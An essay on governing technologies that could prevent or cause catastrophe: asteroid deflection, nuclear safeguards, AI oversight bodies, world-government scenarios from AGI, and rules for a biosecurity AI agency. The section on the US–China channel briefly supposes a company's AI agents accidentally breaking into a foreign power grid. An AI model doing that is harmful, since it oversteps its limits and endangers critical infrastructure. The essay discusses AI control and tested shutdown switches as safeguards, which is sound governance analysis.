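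Misuse seems unlikely. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* grants that the technology could also be used as a weapon but does not consider this a pressing worry. A defender only has to make an asteroid miss, whereas an attacker moving one by ten Earth radii would have to get the distance right to within 10% to hit Earth at all, and would need far more precision to hit a particular country. The attack would take years, telescopes might detect it, and other countries could try to push the asteroid back. A state with nuclear missiles already has a faster and more accurate weapon.

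Present technology is also too weak to move a large asteroid far. A one-kilometre asteroid of similar density has about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos, so moving it by one Earth radius in ten years would take roughly 700 impacts like DART's. Space agencies would probably have to use nuclear explosives instead, and keeping those ready in space would make the dilemma serious.

Even an honest deflection mission could harm somebody. The possible impact sites of the asteroid 2024 YR4 stretched from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia, so a push that was too weak could have moved the impact from one country to another. The second country would reasonably want a say before the launch, but the planning group has no power to settle such a dispute.

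The easiest way to avoid Sagan and Ostro's dilemma is to wait until there is a target before building a full deflection system. Until then, governments can keep searching with telescopes, which cannot redirect an asteroid, and test the basic method on a harmless one, as NASA did. Telescope surveys have already found nearly all the large asteroids, which has removed most of the known risk.

### How far the dilemma applies to AI

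AI systems that steer other technologies pose the same dilemma, because a system that can block a dangerous project can also block a rival's. But if an AI system halved the risk from engineered pandemics, which Toby Ord estimates at one in thirty, it would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in sixty per century. That is more than 1,000 times the benefit of the permanent asteroid system, so the AI system could be worth having even if its chance of catastrophic misuse were much higher than the asteroid system's.

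But misuse is also much more likely. Politicians would have daily uses for an AI system that reads messages or shuts down computers, such as winning elections or silencing newspapers, whereas they could not use an asteroid for either purpose. They could abuse the system quickly and in secret, and other countries might be unable to reverse the result.

Separating watching from acting is also harder. A surveillance system gives its owner power over people even if its operators never make an arrest, whereas a telescope does not. Governments also can't always wait for a target before they build a way to respond, because an engineered virus might give them days rather than the eight years between the discovery of asteroid 2024 YR4 and its possible impact. The dilemma is milder for narrow systems, such as software that checks DNA orders, because they are of little use against anyone who isn't buying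 DNA.

### What made control workable

Four features helped nuclear safeguards and asteroid defence to work, though to different degrees.

| Feature | Nuclear safeguards | Asteroid defence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible materials | Uranium and plutonium are scarce and leave traces, but secret plants can escape notice | Astronomers can predict most known orbits decades ahead, but objects coming from the Sun's direction are hard to see |
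| Few actors | Only states have built nuclear weapons | Only a few space agencies could launch a mission |
| Shared interest | The nuclear powers wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, but not to disarm | Nobody gains from a natural impact |
| Time to respond | Often months or years, but perhaps only weeks if a country already has highly enriched uranium | Usually years or decades for a known object |

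Shared interest probably mattered most. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to give up nuclear weapons, even though the materials were scarce and very few countries could use them. In the 1960s they agreed to keep the weapons from other countries because both would benefit. Control is harder when a government has something to hide and no longer shares that interest, as with Iran and North Korea. This problem has hardly arisen in asteroid defence.

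AI has less of each feature. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) contrasts atomic bombs, which are expensive and hard to hide, with weaponised AI, which will probably be neither. Counting chips can help detect AI projects, but only large ones. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies develop most AI, while governments controlled early nuclear technology. They also point out that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas they see no obvious level at which more powerful AI would stop being useful. A government could therefore accept a cap on warheads without much fear of a rival getting slightly ahead, but might not tolerate a rival getting slightly ahead in AI.

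Each regime also followed a visible warning. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made radical plans for atomic control respectable within months. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave scars as wide as Earth. Four years later NASA set out to find 90% of the large near-Earth asteroids. Governments may get a similar warning from a failed attack or a smaller accident with AI or biotechnology, but they cannot count on one.

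## Institutions responsible for existential risk today

No national or international body has both the duty and the power to prevent human extinction. Many agencies deal with a single threat, such as asteroids or the theft of nuclear material. A few offices consider the whole range of threats, but they have very little authority. That protects people from an agency that oversteps its powers, but it also means nobody is in a position to run or supervise an AI steering system.

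### The American law of 2022

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022 makes the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for coordinating an assessment of the risks to humanity over the next 30 years. Sixteen groups of officials must take part, including those from the Treasury and NASA. The first report to Congress was due within a year, and another is due every ten years after that.

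The Act defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction. A permanent world tyranny that left everyone alive would not count, although it might be a "global catastrophic risk", which covers anything that seriously sets back civilisation worldwide. The definition therefore gives officials little reason to ask whether a system built to prevent extinction could end up ruling people.

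RAND carried out the first assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the department published it around the end of October 2024, about ten months after the report to Congress was due. The assessment found that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes were steady or falling, so human activity accounted for the increase.

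The evidence was much better for some threats than for others. The largest volcanic eruptions happen about once in 15,000 years, which gives a 0.2% chance of one in the next 30 years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. Willis and colleagues found little data or rigorous modelling for AI, and they called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. Their table of possible measures lists none for improving response and recovery after an AI disaster, because nobody knows what form it would take.

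They recommend that governments draw up plans when an assessment rests on adequate evidence. Officials who followed only this advice would have good plans for volcanoes but none for AI. Their recommendation to adapt planning to uncertainties that nobody can resolve is more useful here.

The Act also requires a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe. The planners must assume that hospitals, power and water have failed, that state governments have largely stopped working, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. The strategy goes into an annex to the federal emergency plans. FEMA must test it in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. However, the U.S. Code sets no deadline for adding the annex, so the later deadlines may never take effect. The public record does not clearly show that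 anyone has finished the annex.

A national preparedness exercise began in April 2026, though not necessarily under this Act. Legis1 reports that the federal government has no formal system for tracking what it learns from such exercises. In May, a council reviewing FEMA recommended that state and local governments lead disaster response, with federal support, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026). This may suit floods and hurricanes, but the Act's planners must assume that those governments are unable to function.

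*Senate Report 117-254* describes a U.S. bill that would have created a committee of several agencies to deal with catastrophic risk. The final Act gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. He can warn Congress that a laboratory endangers humanity, but the Act does not let him close it. This arrangement has an advantage, because an office that both judges a danger and holds the emergency powers has a reason to exaggerate the danger. But the next report is not due until December 2033, and AI will have changed greatly by then.

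### The United Nations

In 2020 the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched UN documents for discussion of existential risks, and concluded that international bodies could do much more to consider them. Such a search is a rough measure of what an organisation does, because health officials may prepare for a terrible pandemic without using the word "existential", and the leader of an island state may use it to describe losing her country to the sea.

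The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) has since addressed the subject directly in *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a briefing note on what drives global and existential catastrophes, which emphasises human choices. UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned a review of the field, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), to inform the note. UNDRR can advise governments but cannot make them act.

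The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of the evidence, meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel covers only non-military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The panel could still help governments that have few AI experts of their own, but it has no right to enter data centres or see companies' test results.

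Governments have been careful not to give UN agencies such powers. The pandemic agreement that members of the World Health Organization adopted in May 2025 expressly denies the organisation any authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. The Security Council can issue binding orders, impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, but any permanent member can veto these measures. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members, so the states that could do the most damage can block action against themselves.

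### What anyone can enforce in December 2026

Four newer arrangements deal with the most capable AI systems, and only one has legal force.

| Arrangement | What it involves | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments exchange information about AI dangers and emergencies | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Six technology companies promise internal controls and outside audits | Nothing by law |
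| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to give independent experts access | Only what each company agrees to in a contract |
| EU AI Act | Developers must assess and reduce the risks of powerful models they offer in the EU | Documents, access to models, fines and withdrawal from the EU market |

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose AI models in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI used solely for military or national security purposes. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it cannot stop a developer from leaving that market and training the model elsewhere.

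The US–China channel addresses misunderstanding between governments. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid's control systems, Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened and help stop the agents. But Beijing would have to believe the explanation, and neither government is required to report anything. As of mid-November, the emergency mechanism was not yet working.

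Evaluators who work inside a company may learn more than a regulator, since they can study a model before its release and talk to the people who made it, but they cannot order anyone to stop. Their main options are publishing what they know and resigning, and a strict confidentiality agreement would leave them only resignation. The White House Accord has a similar weakness, because an auditor hired by a company may worry about losing its client.

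The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in testing, verification and accountability. At most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report leaves out military AI, and because it relies on public information, it may overstate how well laws work in practice.

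### Four models for an international AI institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four bodies that governments could create from scratch or by extending existing ones.

| Model | What it would do | Precedent | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Help experts to agree on the opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to draw on, and political pressure |
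| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization | AI changes faster than standards, and states need a reason to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Sharing useful AI may also spread dangerous AI |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research on a large scale | The CERN physics laboratory | Companies may refuse access to their models, and may lose safety staff to the project |

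The UN panel resembles the commission. An IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 scientific papers. There is much less research on the dangers of advanced AI. Government representatives approve the main IPCC summaries line by line, which makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later. But a summary of AI risks that took two years to approve would describe obsolete models.

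The governance organisation might get its standards adopted through trade. Countries can refuse flights from places that lack the civil aviation body's certification, and they could likewise refuse AI from countries without adequate safety rules. That would put pressure on a government whose companies want to export AI, but much less on an army building a system for its own use.

The collaborative comes closest to running an AI steering system. Ho and colleagues suggest that its AI could repair security flaws in vital infrastructure, detect misuse of other systems and monitor compliance with AI rules. They warn that such tools might be exceptionally easy to misuse, since engineers would probably adapt them from very capable general-purpose models. Members would want access in return for funding the collaborative, and each new member would give thieves another place to steal the model from.

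The safety project could avoid some of this risk by studying older models, or by sending questions to new ones without access to their weights, though research into a model's internal workings needs the weights. The project's best work might also happen too far from where companies build the systems it is trying to make safe.

### World government as a by-product

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argue that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. Somebody has to decide whom the AGI obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from catching up. Its board would then decide what happened to the world, even if it chose to hand power back.

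How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how far one project can get without outside help. Hadshar and MacAskill do not claim to know. They think a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government could take it over by force. Other states could threaten a single government, for example by refusing to supply chipmaking equipment. A coalition that controlled the whole chip supply chain would be harder to stop.

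Even so, they prefer a coalition of democracies, because its members could resist if one of them became authoritarian. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, so that they would have less reason to steal or attack the AI. Votes would be weighted, since otherwise around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The weights would be fixed so that no country could gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. They hold these recommendations weakly and do not claim that they are best all things considered.

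Forethought gives three reasons for leaving many countries out. First, the United States would probably never give a global democracy so much power. Second, going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight powers of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. Counting in powers of ten understates the second step, because if the coalition represented 800 million people, nine out of ten people would have no vote on how a possible world government used its power. The third reason, that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian, is better because some survey evidence supports it. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, but only 31% did in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

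The coalition's constitution would be temporary. Forethought models it on Intelsat, a satellite organisation that began under interim rules in 1964 and adopted permanent ones in 1973. Unlike Intelsat's members, who could not conquer anyone if the talks broke down, an AGI project with an overwhelming military advantage could ignore the date for renegotiation. Its designers could train the AGI to stop obeying the board on that date, but the board might order a change to the training first.

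### A world authority, a narrow agency or a club

| | World authority | Narrow agency | Club of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | All the major powers, unless one imposes it | The states that it will inspect | A few like-minded or powerful states |
| Main advantage | It could enforce a ban everywhere | Its powers are of little use for governing people | It can start soon |
| Main danger | Nobody outside could correct it | States can ignore its findings | Countries outside may race against it |

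Small groups of countries reach agreement more easily than large ones. If each country independently had a 95% chance of accepting a set of terms, ten countries would all accept about 60% of the time, and a hundred only 0.6%. Real governments influence one another, so the gap would be smaller, but still large. However, as Ho and colleagues point out, a small group may later find it harder to enlist countries that had no part in writing the rules.

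A narrow agency seems the best of the three for a danger that leaves physical traces, and nuclear safeguards suggest that states will tolerate one. It could not deal with a threat outside its remit or punish a government that expelled its inspectors. The agency could establish the facts while a club imposed penalties, such as refusing to sell chips to violators. Only the world authority could make every country comply, but it is also the only one whose mistakes might be permanent. It would make sense only if the danger were very likely and the other two could not handle it, which nobody has shown for any present threat.

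### Who should decide

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small and unrepresentative group has dominated the study of existential risk. They say this group places a very high value on a vast, technologically advanced future, an outlook they call the "techno-utopian approach". They think most people would reject some of its assumptions. Since these assumptions affect which outcomes count as catastrophes and which remedies seem acceptable, they want a wider range of researchers and more democratic control over policy. They also warn that governments facing a catastrophe tend to grab power, which can make matters worse.

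The institutions described above give this complaint some support. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance funded the literature review and survey behind the UNDRR note. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* had eleven authors, five of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. Its authors also included political scientists from several universities. These ties show how often the same small field advises on the rules and depends on the same few sources of money and employment, but they don't show that the conclusions of either document are wrong.

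A wider group might also make better decisions. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) reviews evidence that groups with varied knowledge and ways of thinking often outperform uniform ones. Some research finds that varied non-experts can outperform experts who all think alike. Much of this evidence comes from small-group experiments and computer models, and a group with varied knowledge does not necessarily have a democratic mandate. The review also gives examples of small, stubborn groups that were right before everyone else, such as the scientists who discovered the damage to the ozone layer. A field that needed public agreement before studying a danger might have missed the ozone damage.

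Citizens can debate in advance when officials may impose a quarantine and for how long, and they can judge afterwards whether the officials kept to the rules. Defenders of expert control can point to the need for speed, but that need prevents public debate only while the virus is spreading.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with democracy because some of it is necessary. Publishing a recipe for a pathogen, for example, could cause the disaster. Several countries let selected legislators read intelligence files, and a similar committee could examine the evidence behind an emergency order. Its members might grow too close to the officials they supervise. Replacing them regularly would help, but it would leave the committee with less experience.

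People who argue that experts should be in control confuse estimating a risk with deciding whether to accept it. Biologists are best placed to estimate that a line of research has, say, a one in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic, but they have no special authority to decide whether a possible cancer treatment is worth that risk to everybody else. The public can also get that decision badly wrong, and a majority may happily accept a danger that falls mainly on people not yet born. Both expert and democratic control therefore need limits.

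### Rules for a body that runs an AI steering system

Suppose several countries set up an agency whose AI monitors wastewater test results and orders for synthetic DNA. If the AI finds signs of an engineered virus, the agency can order a laboratory to stop work. Six rules could restrain the agency, but each would sometimes slow it down.

The agency's founding treaty could limit its remit to biological threats and forbid it to pass data to the police for other purposes. A narrow remit is easy to enforce because outsiders can recognise a breach, but it also leaves gaps. If the treaty had listed only viruses and known bacteria, the agency could not have acted on mirror bacteria when biologists warned about them in 2024. The treaty could borrow the MIRI draft's thirty-day rule for emergency changes, which would let the director add a new threat at once.

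Expiry dates would make the members decide every few years whether they still wanted the agency. But a conspirator could wait for its powers to lapse, especially if one country was threatening to block renewal. The members could reduce this danger by letting the power to close laboratories expire while the power to screen orders continued. Continuing to screen is safer with DNA orders than it would be with messages or cameras, because watching people is itself a form of control.

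Authority could also be split, so that one body decided what the AI looked for and another decided when to act. The cost in time can be large. A virus that spreads from each person to three others every five days infects 55% more people during a two-day discussion. One way round this is to require more approval for longer closures:

| Length of closure | Who must approve it |
|---|---|
| Up to 48 hours | The officer on duty |
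| Up to 14 days | Three of five commissioners from different countries |
| Longer | A court, after hearing the laboratory's case |

The officer must not be able to issue a second 48-hour order on the same evidence, because repeated orders could make the closure permanent.

An appeal before every closure would give a guilty laboratory time to destroy evidence or release the virus. The laboratory could instead appeal afterwards and receive compensation if it won. If the agency wrongly closed 20 laboratories a year for two days each, at a cost of €50,000 a day, compensation would come to €2 million. That is cheap for an agency that might prevent a pandemic, and laboratories that expected fair payment would have less reason to resist an inspection. The same approach would fail for an order to bomb a site, because a court could not undo the bombing.

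Public audits create a similar conflict, because details of how the AI detected one plot would help the next plotter avoid detection. The agency could publish the number of closures and successful appeals every month, and release the reasons after two years. Auditors would need to see everything immediately. A year without a successful appeal might mean the agency made no mistakes or the court never dared to overrule it, so the auditors should examine individual cases as well as the totals.

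The last rule requires a tested way to switch the system off. Willis and colleagues suggest keeping the ability to modify or roll back AI systems that cause harm, and the World Internet Conference report recommends preserving options for human takeover and shutdown where the consequences might be hard to reverse. An untested switch offers little assurance. The agency would need 29 successful tests in a row to rule out a failure rate of 10% or more at the usual 95% confidence level, and 299 to rule out a rate of 1% or more. At one test a month, 299 tests would take almost 25 years.

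Each test would also interrupt the protection, and an attacker who knew the date could place an order that day. The agency could test one region at a time, without announcing it, while staff checked that region's orders by hand. This would slow deliveries to honest customers and cost money every year. It would also maintain a trained staff who could take over if the members ever had to switch off the AI for good.
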